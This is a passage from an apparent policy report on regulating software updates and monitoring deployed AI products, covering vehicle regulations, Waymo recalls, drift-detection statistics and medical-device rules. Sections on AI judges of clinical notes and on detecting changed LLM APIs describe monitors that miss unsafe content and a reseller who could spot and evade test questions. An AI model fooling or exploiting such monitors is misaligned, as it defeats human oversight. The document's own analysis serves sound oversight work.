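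Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out the theory behind this approach in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A government can prescribe what a company does, such as fitting two separate brake circuits, or the result it must achieve, such as a maximum stopping distance. It can also require the company to plan by identifying hazards, choosing its own controls and checking that they work. Coglianese and Lazer argue that planning rules are most useful when companies differ too much for one solution to suit them all and regulators cannot easily measure results. One of their cases was food safety, where an inspector cannot see the bacteria in each piece of meat.

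Driving software meets both conditions. Companies build it in different ways, and a version can be replaced long before failure-free testing could show that serious crashes are rare enough. *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), by Coglianese and Colton Crum, extends the argument to AI in general. It compares fixed rules to a guardrail and management rules to a leash, which allows movement but needs somebody to hold it.

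### One update under UN Regulation No. 156

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) applies this approach to vehicle software, for example when a carmaker wants to send out an over-the-air update that makes its lane-keeping function steer more firmly. The EU has required compliance for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024, according to the trade publication SecureWorld.

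A carmaker must first show an approval authority that it has a software update management system, meaning documented procedures for identifying, testing, securing and recording updates. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. A carmaker without this certificate cannot obtain type approval for a vehicle that accepts updates.

Once the steering software is ready, the carmaker has to determine whether it affects anything that an authority has approved. Under the Regulation, the carmaker checks whether the update would make entries in the approval documents wrong, whether the old test results still cover the vehicle, and whether any change to the vehicle's functions affects its approval. UN Regulation No. 79 sets the rules for steering. If the update lets the function turn the wheel harder than it did in the approval tests, those results no longer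 cover the car. A new colour scheme for the music player would not cause this problem.

Because the steering update affects an approved function, the carmaker must notify the authority that approved the steering. The authority may accept the new documents or ask for more tests. It can then extend the existing approval, but a larger change may need a new one. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, described the Regulation's aim in a presentation as software that "is and stays compliant" with the type approval.

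The approved software has an identification number for each regulation it falls under. In an example from UL's *Software update management systems according UNECE R156*, the number for steering software begins with "RX79", followed by the manufacturer's code for the version. An inspector can read the number through the car's standard diagnostic port and compare it with the approval. But the carmaker has to change it only if an update leads to an extended or new approval, so a car could receive ten smaller steering updates and still show the same number. To find out what those updates did, the inspector would need the carmaker's register of the software versions that each number covers.

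Before installation, the carmaker tells the owner what the update is for, what it changes, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable in the meantime. The car must have enough power to finish the installation. If driving during the installation could be unsafe, the carmaker must prevent anyone from driving the car until it is over. If the installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The Regulation doesn't require a rollback if the update installs correctly but makes the car steer badly.

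The carmaker also records the update's purpose, the systems it may affect, whether it sought approval, and confirmation that the update passed its tests. The documents supporting the approval must remain available for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends.

The main weakness of this system is that the carmaker decides whether an update affects an approved function. If it wrongly decides that the steering update does not affect one, the software reaches the cars without the authority's knowledge, and only a later audit or an accident is likely to expose the mistake. The records show that the update passed the carmaker's tests, but the Regulation does not specify how demanding those tests must be.

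Retrained models make the decision harder. In June 2024, UNECE's vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted non-binding guidance on AI in vehicles, which kept the 2023 draft's call for renewed certification when an update significantly modifies a certified function. The drafters first called it a resolution but changed the title to "guidance document" because the work was still immature, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024).

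The guidance leaves "significantly" open to interpretation. Suppose a carmaker retrains the model that detects pedestrians for automatic braking. The function and the approval documents are unchanged, but the old test results came from a different model. A strict authority could decide that those results never cover a retrained model, and would then have to review every retraining. A lenient one could accept them whenever the carmaker's own tests show no decline, and would then rarely review a retrained model.

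### The 2026 rules for automated driving

The two sets of rules that WP.29 adopted on 24 June 2026 rely even more on the company's process. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval and covers cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 contains corresponding requirements that countries with other systems, including self-certification, can adopt. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules depend more on management, argument and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

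A manufacturer first needs a safety management system, which covers the driving system from design to retirement and is subject to audit. The management system assigns responsibility for safety and sets out how the company finds hazards, makes decisions and responds to incidents. For instance, the company should be able to say who has the authority to take its vehicles off the road on a Sunday night.

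The manufacturer then submits a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, the manufacturer might claim that a robotaxi handles roadworks safely, break this down into recognising cones, obeying signs and slowing down, and support each part with simulations, track tests and drives on public roads. It must also show that the simulations are credible. The rules set no single numerical threshold for performance, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* describes the standard as driving at least as well as a competent human. Approval therefore depends heavily on the assessor's ability to recognise a weak argument even when it is well written.

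After launch, the manufacturer monitors its vehicles, which carry a recorder for safety-relevant data, and reports "critical and significant occurrences" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). These reports can show that a claim in the safety case was wrong, for example if vehicles that passed every simulated roadworks test keep entering real roadworks.

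An update to an approved driving system goes through the same steps as the steering update, because Regulation No. 156 covers any software relevant to a type approval. The manufacturer also has to revisit the safety case, because its evidence came from the earlier version. It is less settled how large a change should trigger a fresh review. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters put "system updates and thresholds" on a list of subjects for further work in spring 2026.

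The question is especially difficult for end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing the car's path. A carmaker with separate programs for steering, braking and detection can argue that an update to one does not affect the others. Retraining an end-to-end model could change all of its driving at once. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the drafters consider specific requirements for these systems. Japan's concerns include limited insight into the model's decisions and difficulty in reproducing its behaviour and finding the cause of an accident (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The same month, the European Commission proposed requiring an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

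Regulation No. 185 is not yet law. The UN Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July 2026, and the UN issued its notification two days later, giving governments six months to object. If no more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying 1958 agreement object, the Regulation will take effect in late January 2027, except in countries that have opted out or postponed it. S&P Global's report that the rules would be in force within a month was wrong about this Regulation.

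Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada, and it has no such waiting period. But it does not apply directly to manufacturers. A country that votes for a global regulation agrees to start its own adoption procedure and may still decide not to adopt it. In November 2026, the drafters submitted a guide to interpreting both sets of rules, including the structure of a safety case and monitoring after launch. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

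### Updates in the United States and China

American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves a vehicle or an update before release. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days and repair it free of charge. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall. In a software recall, the repair is often another over-the-air update. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars this way to add safeguards to Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the new safeguards were adequate.

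American regulators are considering some of the same management tools as the UN, but only as voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026, NHTSA opened a one-year comment period on new guidance for automated driving, which may include chapters on safety management systems, safety cases and driving through roadworks.

In China, a carmaker has to contact the government before it sends out any update. Under a 2022 notice from the industry ministry, it first files information about its capacity to manage updates and the models concerned. What it must do next depends on the update:

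- If the update does not alter the vehicle's performance in safety, environmental protection, energy use or theft prevention, the carmaker files it and can then go ahead.
- If it does, the carmaker must also submit evidence that the vehicle still complies. If the update alters technical parameters in the vehicle's approval, the carmaker has to have the approval amended first.
- If it concerns automated driving at Level 3 or above, where the system drives by itself under some conditions, the ministry must approve it.

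In February 2025, the ministry and China's market regulator tightened these rules, partly to stop carmakers from repairing defects through updates without declaring a recall. A mandatory Chinese standard similar to Regulation No. 156 has also applied to new vehicle types since January 2026.

Chinese authorities hear about every lawful update. European authorities hear about updates that the carmaker considers relevant to an approval, and American authorities hear mainly about those that repair a safety defect. An official with a thousand filings will read few of them closely, but the filings give investigators a dated list of what changed. The disadvantage is that filing delays updates, which matters most when an update fixes a dangerous fault.

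### Waymo's freeway recall

A recall by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, shows how a software repair can fail. Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) begins with six incidents in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April 2026, in which its vehicles drove past signs closing a ramp and entered freeway construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve how the vehicles responded to closures. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June its internal Safety Board decided on a recall.

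The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Their software either failed to recognise a construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The repair improved recognition, changed the priorities and made a vehicle slow down when it detected a possible construction zone. Waymo started installing the new software on 16 June, began resuming freeway trips on 25 June, and had updated every vehicle capable of driverless operation by 29 June.

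The repair did not solve the problem. Waymo vehicles had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing recurring incursions despite corrective action (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips in all its markets and issued a second recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. On 23 November, Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that the company was still working on a remedy. Waymo said the autumn incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

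It is harder to say whether the June update helped. The first recall report describes 13 incidents over 38 days in spring, and the second recall covers 11 over 40 days in autumn. But the fleet had grown by autumn, Waymo had suspended some freeway driving during the spring period, and the spring count leaves out "other events" that the company also considered. Nobody outside the company can calculate whether the incident rate fell, because they don't have the number of freeway miles driven past roadworks.

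An earlier Waymo recall raises similar doubts. In December 2025, the company recalled software that could let a vehicle slow or stop for a school bus and then pass it while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) identifies the defective software as versions released from 20 August 2025 until, but not including, the 5 November release. This suggests an ordinary update introduced the fault. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo said its repair made the vehicles better than human drivers in this situation, but the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five further incidents that November. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the repair, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete.

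Waymo did several things that the UN rules require of a manufacturer. It monitored its vehicles, a safety committee met the day after the May incidents, and the company restricted operations and updated thousands of vehicles within two weeks. But it apparently lacked a test that could show whether the repair would work on real freeways. Under Regulation No. 185, an authority could have asked for evidence of this before extending the approval. It is impossible to know whether the authority would have recognised that the evidence was too weak.

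### When management rules work

The best-known evidence on management-based regulation comes from pollution. In the 1990s, several American states required factories to plan how to use or release less of certain toxic chemicals, usually without requiring them to carry out the plan. In 2007, Lori Bennear compared factories under these laws with factories elsewhere and found that the laws reduced reported releases by roughly 30%. The effect disappeared after about six years, perhaps because the factories had already made all the cheap improvements, or perhaps because planning had become a routine that nobody took seriously.

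Both the success and the fading are relevant to vehicles, though the comparison is imperfect. A factory that wastes fewer chemicals often saves money, so its managers have a reason to act on a good plan. A carmaker that tests an update for another month loses time and money, and the benefit is an avoided accident. Coglianese and Lazer expected management rules to need more enforcement where the company's interests differ more from the public's. For updates, this suggests that regulators should pay most attention to releases with a commercial deadline, such as a new driving function the company has already advertised.

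Paperwork can also improve without much change in what people do. In a 2009 study of safety management systems in Australian mining, Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair found that mistrust within companies could make the systems ineffective. Head office designed the system, but managers and workers at some mines complied only on paper. An auditor who visited only head office would have formed too favourable a view of the system.

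The Boeing 737 MAX is a more serious example, and concerns the kind of decision that Regulation No. 156 leaves to carmakers. The American aviation authority had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's staff. During development, Boeing extended an automatic flight-control function so that it could move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The function repeatedly pushed the nose down in two crashes that killed 346 people. In 2019, an international panel of regulators found that the authority had not known enough about the function to assess it independently. Procedures existed for reporting and assessing changes, but they did not give the people who needed to judge this one full information about it.

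Defenders of management rules can fairly answer that the alternatives have the same weakness. An authority that tests the finished product also depends on the company to declare what has changed, and will also miss rare failures. Waymo says its vehicles are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A fixed test of crash avoidance might well have passed software that entered closed lanes without hitting anything. Under a working management system, the company at least has a duty to look for problems that no official thought to test for.

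Such a system is harder to fake if auditors examine decisions as well as procedures. An auditor could randomly select 20 past updates that a carmaker had classified as irrelevant to its approvals and classify them independently. If the carmaker had misclassified one in ten, the auditor would have an 88% chance of finding at least one mistake, assuming she recognises mistakes when she sees them. If it had misclassified one in a hundred, the chance would be only 18%, and she would need to check about 300 updates to raise it to 95%. A small audit can therefore expose a carmaker that often misclassifies updates, but is likely to miss an isolated mistake.

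This approach also assumes that the company is large enough to have a process worth auditing. Waymo has a safety committee and a board above it. The home-care robot's manufacturer might have twelve employees, one of whom writes the updates, tests them and decides whether they are significant. It could buy a set of procedures from a consultant within a week, but the same person would still be checking her own work. For a company like that, an authority would learn more from testing the robot than from auditing its manufacturer's procedures.

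## Measuring whether a product has become less safe

Outsiders could not tell from Waymo's incident counts whether its repair had helped, because they did not know how many miles its vehicles had driven. To find out whether a product has become less safe, someone has to measure its performance the same way before and after the change, and count the occasions on which it could have failed.

### What a monitoring system needs

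Suppose the home-care robot's manufacturer wants to know whether the fall detector still works. It recruits 1,000 households that agree to report every fall, whether or not the robot detected it, and they report about ten a week in total. The manufacturer can then calculate the share of falls that the detector missed, which is more useful than a count of complaints because it also accounts for the falls that the robot detected.

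The manufacturer also needs a baseline. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues point out in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points* that monitoring has to begin with a period in which the product is working properly. Suppose the detector misses 5% of falls in its first few months, and the manufacturer uses that rate as the baseline. If the detector was already getting worse during those months, its later performance will be compared with a standard that is too low.

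Monitoring also needs a threshold for action. If ten falls occur each week, a detector that misses 5% of falls will miss two or more in about one week in twelve by chance, so the manufacturer cannot investigate every bad week.

Someone must also have a duty to respond when the figures cross the threshold. According to *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, finding the cause of an alarm in a hospital takes close cooperation between the developer, healthcare providers, IT staff and statisticians. Each of them can easily assume that another has started investigating. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) recommends that AI companies make one senior person, with a support team, accountable for risks after release.

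Finally, the manufacturer has to record which version each robot was running. Suppose the detector starts missing more falls in the week after half the households received an update. If the manufacturer can sort the falls by version, it can compare the updated households with the rest. Otherwise, it may never know whether the update or the dark winter afternoons caused the extra misses. The record should also cover models that run on other companies' servers.

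### Changed inputs and changed answers

Engineers distinguish data drift, a change in a model's inputs, from concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Data drift occurs when, for example, the robot's owner starts using a walking frame. For concept drift, MHRA's *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies (real-world monitoring)* gives the example of a tool that diagnoses Covid-19 from symptoms and becomes less accurate when a new variant causes different symptoms. Something similar would happen to the robot if its owner joined an online exercise class, because a person lying on the living-room floor would then usually be stretching, whereas before she had nearly always fallen.

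Detecting each kind takes different data. The manufacturer can compare this month's images with last year's without knowing which of them show real falls, and this may be enough to reveal the walking frame. But the images of the exercise class could look just like the old images of falls, so the manufacturer would need to know whether anyone had actually fallen.

A product's performance score can stay steady while its inputs change. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, a 2024 study, tested three detection methods on medical images, including chest X-rays from the period when Covid-19 emerged. It found that performance alone was a poor proxy for data drift, and that how well the methods detected drift depended heavily on the number of samples. But many input changes are harmless, and a fall detector's manufacturer that investigated every new carpet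 would have little time left for the changes that cause missed falls.

### The cumulative sum chart

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart can monitor the detector by adding each month's results to the evidence from earlier months. Comparing each month separately with the baseline would be simplest, but one month brings only about 40 falls, and each comparison would ignore the earlier evidence. The statistician E. S. Page introduced the CUSUM method in 1954 for industrial processes, and hospitals later adopted it to monitor surgery.

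The manufacturer first chooses an acceptable error rate and the lowest rate it considers unacceptable, here 5% and 10%. It starts a running score at zero and updates it after every confirmed fall. The size of each step is the logarithm of a ratio, namely the probability of that result at the 10% rate divided by its probability at the 5% rate:

- If the detector missed the fall, the manufacturer adds ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693.
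- If it caught the fall, the manufacturer subtracts 0.054, because ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054.

A miss is twice as likely at the higher rate, so it adds a lot to the score. A correct result is only slightly less likely at that rate, so it takes almost 13 of them to cancel out one miss. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) gives the full rule as Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Wₜ), where Cₜ is the score after case t and Wₜ is the step for that case. The score never goes below zero, because otherwise a good year could push it so low that a later decline would take longer to detect.

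Suppose the detector misses the first fall, so the score rises to 0.69. The detector then catches the next ten falls, and the score drops to 0.15. Another miss raises it to 0.85. The manufacturer has set the alarm at 4, so six misses in a row would trigger it from a score of zero.

While the detector misses 5% of falls, 20 falls bring on average one miss and 19 correct results, which together lower the score by about 0.33. The score therefore keeps returning to zero. If the miss rate doubles to 10%, every ten falls raise the score by about 0.21 on average. At that pace, the score would take roughly 190 falls to climb from zero to 4. The true average is about 160, because the score cannot go below zero, which limits how far runs of correct results set it back. At ten falls a week, the alarm comes after about 16 weeks on average.

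In that time, the detector misses about 16 of the 160 falls in these households, instead of 8. If all ten thousand robots have the same fault, about 80 more falls go undetected before anyone notices it.

The manufacturer could detect the problem sooner by lowering the alarm threshold. With a threshold of 2, detection takes about 65 falls, or six and a half weeks, but the chart also raises a false alarm about every 365 falls, or once in eight months. With a threshold of 4, false alarms come about every 3,800 falls, which is less than once in seven years. For a fall detector, finding a fault two months earlier seems worth an unnecessary investigation every eight months, though staff may respond more slowly after several false alarms.

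Prathapan and colleagues, several of whom work at the FDA, found the same trade-off when they simulated a performance score that dropped from 0.86 to 0.83. With a threshold of 4 standard deviations, the chart took 26.5 days on average to detect the drop and raised a false alarm about every 404 days. Raising the threshold to 5 increased the detection time to 37 days and the interval between false alarms to 1,251 days. The software tool *AIM-CU* calculates suitable settings and the expected detection delay from the false alarm rate the user will accept. Regulators could ask manufacturers to report that delay, since it determines how many people a fault will affect before anyone investigates.

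Delays in detecting a decline in safety come mostly from a shortage of cases. Hubig and colleagues simulated control charts, which are meant to signal when performance deteriorates, for hospitals in Bavaria. Authorities there compared annual averages, and up to a year and a half could pass between an event and any intervention. Charts could shorten this considerably for large hospitals. But in small ones, with about seven relevant cases a year, most charts raised no alarm within a year even when performance had deteriorated. A manufacturer can get more cases by pooling data from all its customers, though a pooled chart may miss a decline at one hospital.

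*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) also describes another chart, based on a moving average that gives recent cases more weight, and presents it as more convenient and about as effective. Whichever chart the manufacturer uses, someone still has to supply the correct answers.

### When correct answers are late or missing

If a fall detector misses a fall, the household may report it the same evening, but a skin cancer missed by a diagnostic tool can take months to discover. Some errors may never be reported, such as when someone falls and gets up without help. Until the errors are known, the performance chart shows how the product used to perform.

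One way round this is to chart the product's outputs instead of its accuracy. *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) monitored the share of mammograms that a model marked as negative, which can be counted without waiting for a diagnosis. When this share shifted by 1.5 times its normal variation, the chart detected the change within five days on average, with about 293 days between false alarms.

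The share of positive results can also change because the patients have changed. To account for this, *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study from 2026, first estimates how likely each scan is to get a positive result, given details such as the patient's age and sex. It then uses charts to detect a doubling or halving of the odds. An influx of older patients should therefore not set off an alarm, but a new camera that makes healthy tissue look diseased should.

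Charts like these give early warning but cannot measure accuracy. If the fall detector began missing real falls and mistaking an equal number of exercise sessions for falls, the total number of alerts would stay the same. A manufacturer should use the charts to decide when to check a sample of cases by hand.

Products that state probabilities pose a further problem, because a single outcome can't prove a stated probability wrong. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, describe a device that gives a healthy patient an 80% chance of having a disease. That might be a reasonable estimate, since one in five such patients should turn out to be healthy. But if the device gives 100 patients an 80% chance each and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are too high. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application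 to concept drift* (2025) adapts the CUSUM chart to signal when the stated probabilities stop matching the outcomes, though it can do this only after the outcomes are known.

### Averages that hide harm to a group

Suppose a tenth of the falls involve people with walking frames, and an update raises the miss rate for them from 5% to 30%. The overall rate rises only to 7.5%, and the main chart takes about 400 falls, or 40 weeks, to raise an alarm. A separate chart for people with walking frames would need only about 25 falls. At one fall a week, it would raise the alarm about 15 weeks sooner.

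More charts also bring more false alarms. If the manufacturer divides the same falls by age, sex, walking aid and lighting, it will get about four times as many false alarms as with a single chart. It would do better to choose in advance the few groups where it has reason to expect trouble, such as those with little training data.

A product's average performance can also fall when a group it serves poorly makes up a larger share of cases. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) examines a cancer detection model that performed worse for certain groups of women, including those aged 80 and over. When researchers added more cases from these groups to the incoming data, a CUSUM chart quickly signalled the drop in overall sensitivity, although the model's performance for these women had not changed. A chart that compares a product only with its own past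 will not reveal such a weakness until the affected group's share of cases grows, so the manufacturer also has to check the baseline for each group.

### Advice that changes the outcome

If the robot also warns its owner when she looks unsteady, she may sit down and not fall. The manufacturer's records then show a warning without a fall, which looks like a false alarm. The more often people follow the warnings, the less accurate the robot appears. A model that predicts sepsis also appears less accurate if doctors treat the patients it flags and prevent the disease.

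Retraining on such records could make the product worse, because the new version would learn that unsteady people seldom fall. The manufacturer could avoid this by withholding the warning in a small random share of cases and counting the falls there. This gives a clean comparison, but few people would accept withholding a warning that is known to prevent injuries. Withholding is easier to justify for a new function whose benefit is still uncertain.

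A product's advice can also distort the reference answers used to test it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists reading mammograms. If those radiologists also provided the reference answers, some of the model's mistakes would be scored as correct. An easy remedy is to hide the product's output from the people who check a sample of cases.

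### Text that has no single right answer

Whether a patient fell has one correct answer, but there are many acceptable ways to summarise a patient's notes. The best available check is usually for clinicians to compare the summary with the record. They cannot check everything that AI now writes, since one vendor's system alone drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week. Companies therefore use a second AI model to score each text against written criteria.

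The delegates at the British workshop suspected that such a judge would share the first model's blind spots. Abou Mrad and colleagues report evidence of a serious one. Across eight designs, AI judges readily spotted added or altered facts in a note, but were little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. A judge could well pass a summary that left out an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. Telling the judges to check for completeness did not solve the problem, though results partly improved when the judge went through the transcript and looked for each fact in the note.

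High agreement between a judge and clinicians can also be misleading. Suppose clinicians consider 5 of 100 notes unsafe. A judge that passes all five and wrongly rejects five safe notes agrees with the clinicians on 90% of notes but catches none of the unsafe ones. Something similar happened in an evaluation of a system that supports decisions about children's care, where judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. A manufacturer therefore has to report how many unsafe texts its judge misses, as well as how often the judge agrees with people.

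The judge may also change. In an audit of three commercial note-taking products, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79%. If the judge's developer releases a new version, the product's scores may change even though the product is the same. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that companies keep the judge's configuration fixed and regularly have it rescore a set of old cases to check whether it has shifted. Clinicians should also review a random sample of new cases, including ones the judge passed, and a CUSUM chart can track how often they disagree with it.

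This brings back some of the human work that the judge was meant to save, and experts also disagree with one another. When three urologists applied the same guidelines to the same 124 consultations, their agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful was only slight to fair. On questions such as whether a note is complete enough, a monitor can show at most whether the judge stays within the range of clinicians' opinions.

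### Detecting unannounced changes in a remote model

Remote models, like the one behind the robot's speech service, do change without notice. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists several cases from 2025. Rogue employees or faulty updates altered the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok three times, and the changes reached users. Faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded its Claude models' answers for weeks before anyone detected the cause, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to one model.

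Customers who cannot inspect a model can still send it the same questions again and compare the answers. In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou did this with the March and June versions of GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT. When they asked whether certain numbers were prime, the share of correct answers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. When they asked it to write programs, the share that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many people took these results as proof that ChatGPT was getting worse.

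The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had confused behaviour with ability. All the numbers it tested were prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't, so neither could tell whether a number was prime. The June version also put formatting marks around the programs it wrote, which the study counted as a failure even when the program was correct.

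The study's results did not show a loss of ability, but for a product that depends on the model, behaviour often matters more. If the robot's software passed the model's output straight to another program, a few new formatting marks could stop the software working. The study was therefore better evidence that remote models change without warning than that they deteriorate.

In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin turned the comparison into a formal statistical test called model equality testing. The tester collects many answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then measures how much the two sets differ. Of the 31 commercial services they tested that offered Meta's Llama models, 11 differed from the versions Meta had published. Continuous monitoring with this method is expensive because it needs many queries.

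Later methods are much cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities that a language model calculates for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). When the model is changed, these probabilities shift even if it still chooses the same word. The method requests a single token at a time and could detect a change as small as one step of further training. But only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a popular gateway, disclosed these probabilities.

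Chauvin and colleagues got similar sensitivity from the text alone. Services usually let customers turn down the randomness in a model's answers. At the lowest setting, most prompts always produce the same first token, but for some prompts two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely, so the answer varies, and a tiny change in the model can break the tie. To find such prompts, the researchers sent random inputs three times each and kept those that produced more than one answer. They later sent these prompts again to check whether the pattern of answers had changed. For most of the services they tested, finding the prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests, and the method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones that rely only on text.

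A method from October 2026 checks whether a model has changed by having it choose at random, many times, from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Language models, like people, are bad at choosing randomly, and each model picks some options more often than others. Suppose a model picks 7 in 60 of 100 attempts one week and in 40 of 100 the next. If the model had stayed the same, a difference this large would arise by chance only about once in 200 comparisons. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used five such questions in a test of 250 requests, and detected most substitutions among 16 models. For the four models whose costs they analysed, a test cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents.

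The test is designed to catch resellers who secretly supply a cheaper model, and it needs a trusted source of the real model for comparison. A dishonest reseller could recognise the test questions and use the real model to answer them. The robot's manufacturer has a simpler task if it only wants to know whether its supplier's service has changed since last month, because it can compare new answers with the ones it stored.

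None of these tests can show whether a change is harmful. In some cases, Miao and colleagues' test detected a difference after only a small change to the standing instructions, although the model was the same. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, a daily test of an unchanged service would produce about 18 a year. The manufacturer can sensibly use a cheap test to decide when to run a more expensive one, in which it plays the service several hundred recordings of elderly people asking for help and checks how the robot responds.

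### What the law requires

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their products perform throughout their lifetime, so that they can check whether the products still comply. Where relevant, providers must also analyse how a product interacts with other AI systems. The vendor of the ward monitor in CERRE's hospital example would therefore have to consider the risk scores the monitor depends on.

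The provider must describe its approach in a post-market monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The Act originally required the Commission to set a binding template by February 2026. Under the text adopted by the Council of the EU (2026), the Commission must instead issue guidance that includes a template by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first high-risk rules apply. Until then, as *Navigating uncharted waters* notes in a discussion of AI in radiology, it remains unclear what a good monitoring system looks like. The Article sets no limit on how long detection may take, so a manufacturer could have a well-organised plan with a chart that takes three years to show that errors have doubled.

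Medical devices with high-risk AI must also meet the monitoring rules in EU medical device law, as *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* explains. Those rules add clinical follow-up after sale.

New rules for all medical devices in Great Britain took effect on 16 June 2025, according to MHRA's *First major overhaul of medical device regulation comes into force*. Manufacturers must have a plan for collecting and evaluating data while a device is in use. BSI's *Great Britain’s Updated Post-Market Surveillance Requirements Now in Force* explains that manufacturers of medium- and high-risk devices must also produce periodic safety update reports, while manufacturers of other devices write a simpler report. The rules also shorten the deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The MHRA expects hospitals to help manufacturers with monitoring. This help is essential for software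 because the hospital usually holds the diagnoses that show whether the product was right.

In the United States, makers of medical devices have long had to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. The FDA went further for AI devices in January 2025, saying in non-binding draft guidance that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan", as *From Bench to Bedside* reports. The FDA later asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in practice, according to MedTech Dive. This request suggests that the agency had not settled the question.

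### How much data reaches regulators

Companies have not always monitored their products when required to. *Navigating uncharted waters* reports that the Dutch health inspectorate visited 13 medical device companies in 2023 and 2024 and found post-market monitoring insufficient at all of them. Nearly half had no monitoring plan, although EU medical device law already required one. The sample is small, and the inspectorate may have chosen these companies because it expected problems. But *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a study by Dolin and colleagues that found a similar gap in the United States, where only about 9% of healthcare AI products with FDA approval had a plan for surveillance after release.

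The FDA's main source of information on devices in use is a database of incident reports called MAUDE. Babic and colleagues examined 823 AI devices and found 943 reports about them from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of these reports. Most concerned either a laboratory system that identifies microbes or a blood glucose meter connected to an app. These products were not necessarily the most dangerous. Their manufacturers may have been the most conscientious about reporting, and the database does not record how often people used each device.

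Many of the reports would be of little help to an investigator. All 943 lacked the location of the incident, about a third lacked the date, and 73% did not state whether the person reporting it was a health professional. This information was missing more often than in reports on medical devices in general. Both reported deaths involved users of the glucose meter, and neither report indicated that the meter was responsible.

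The main problem, which better forms would not solve, is that the system collects individual incidents. If a product's miss rate rises gradually from 5% to 10%, there is no single event that anyone would recognise as a malfunction, and Babic and colleagues point out that drift by itself is not reportable. A doctor who finds a product useless will probably stop paying attention to it rather than report it.

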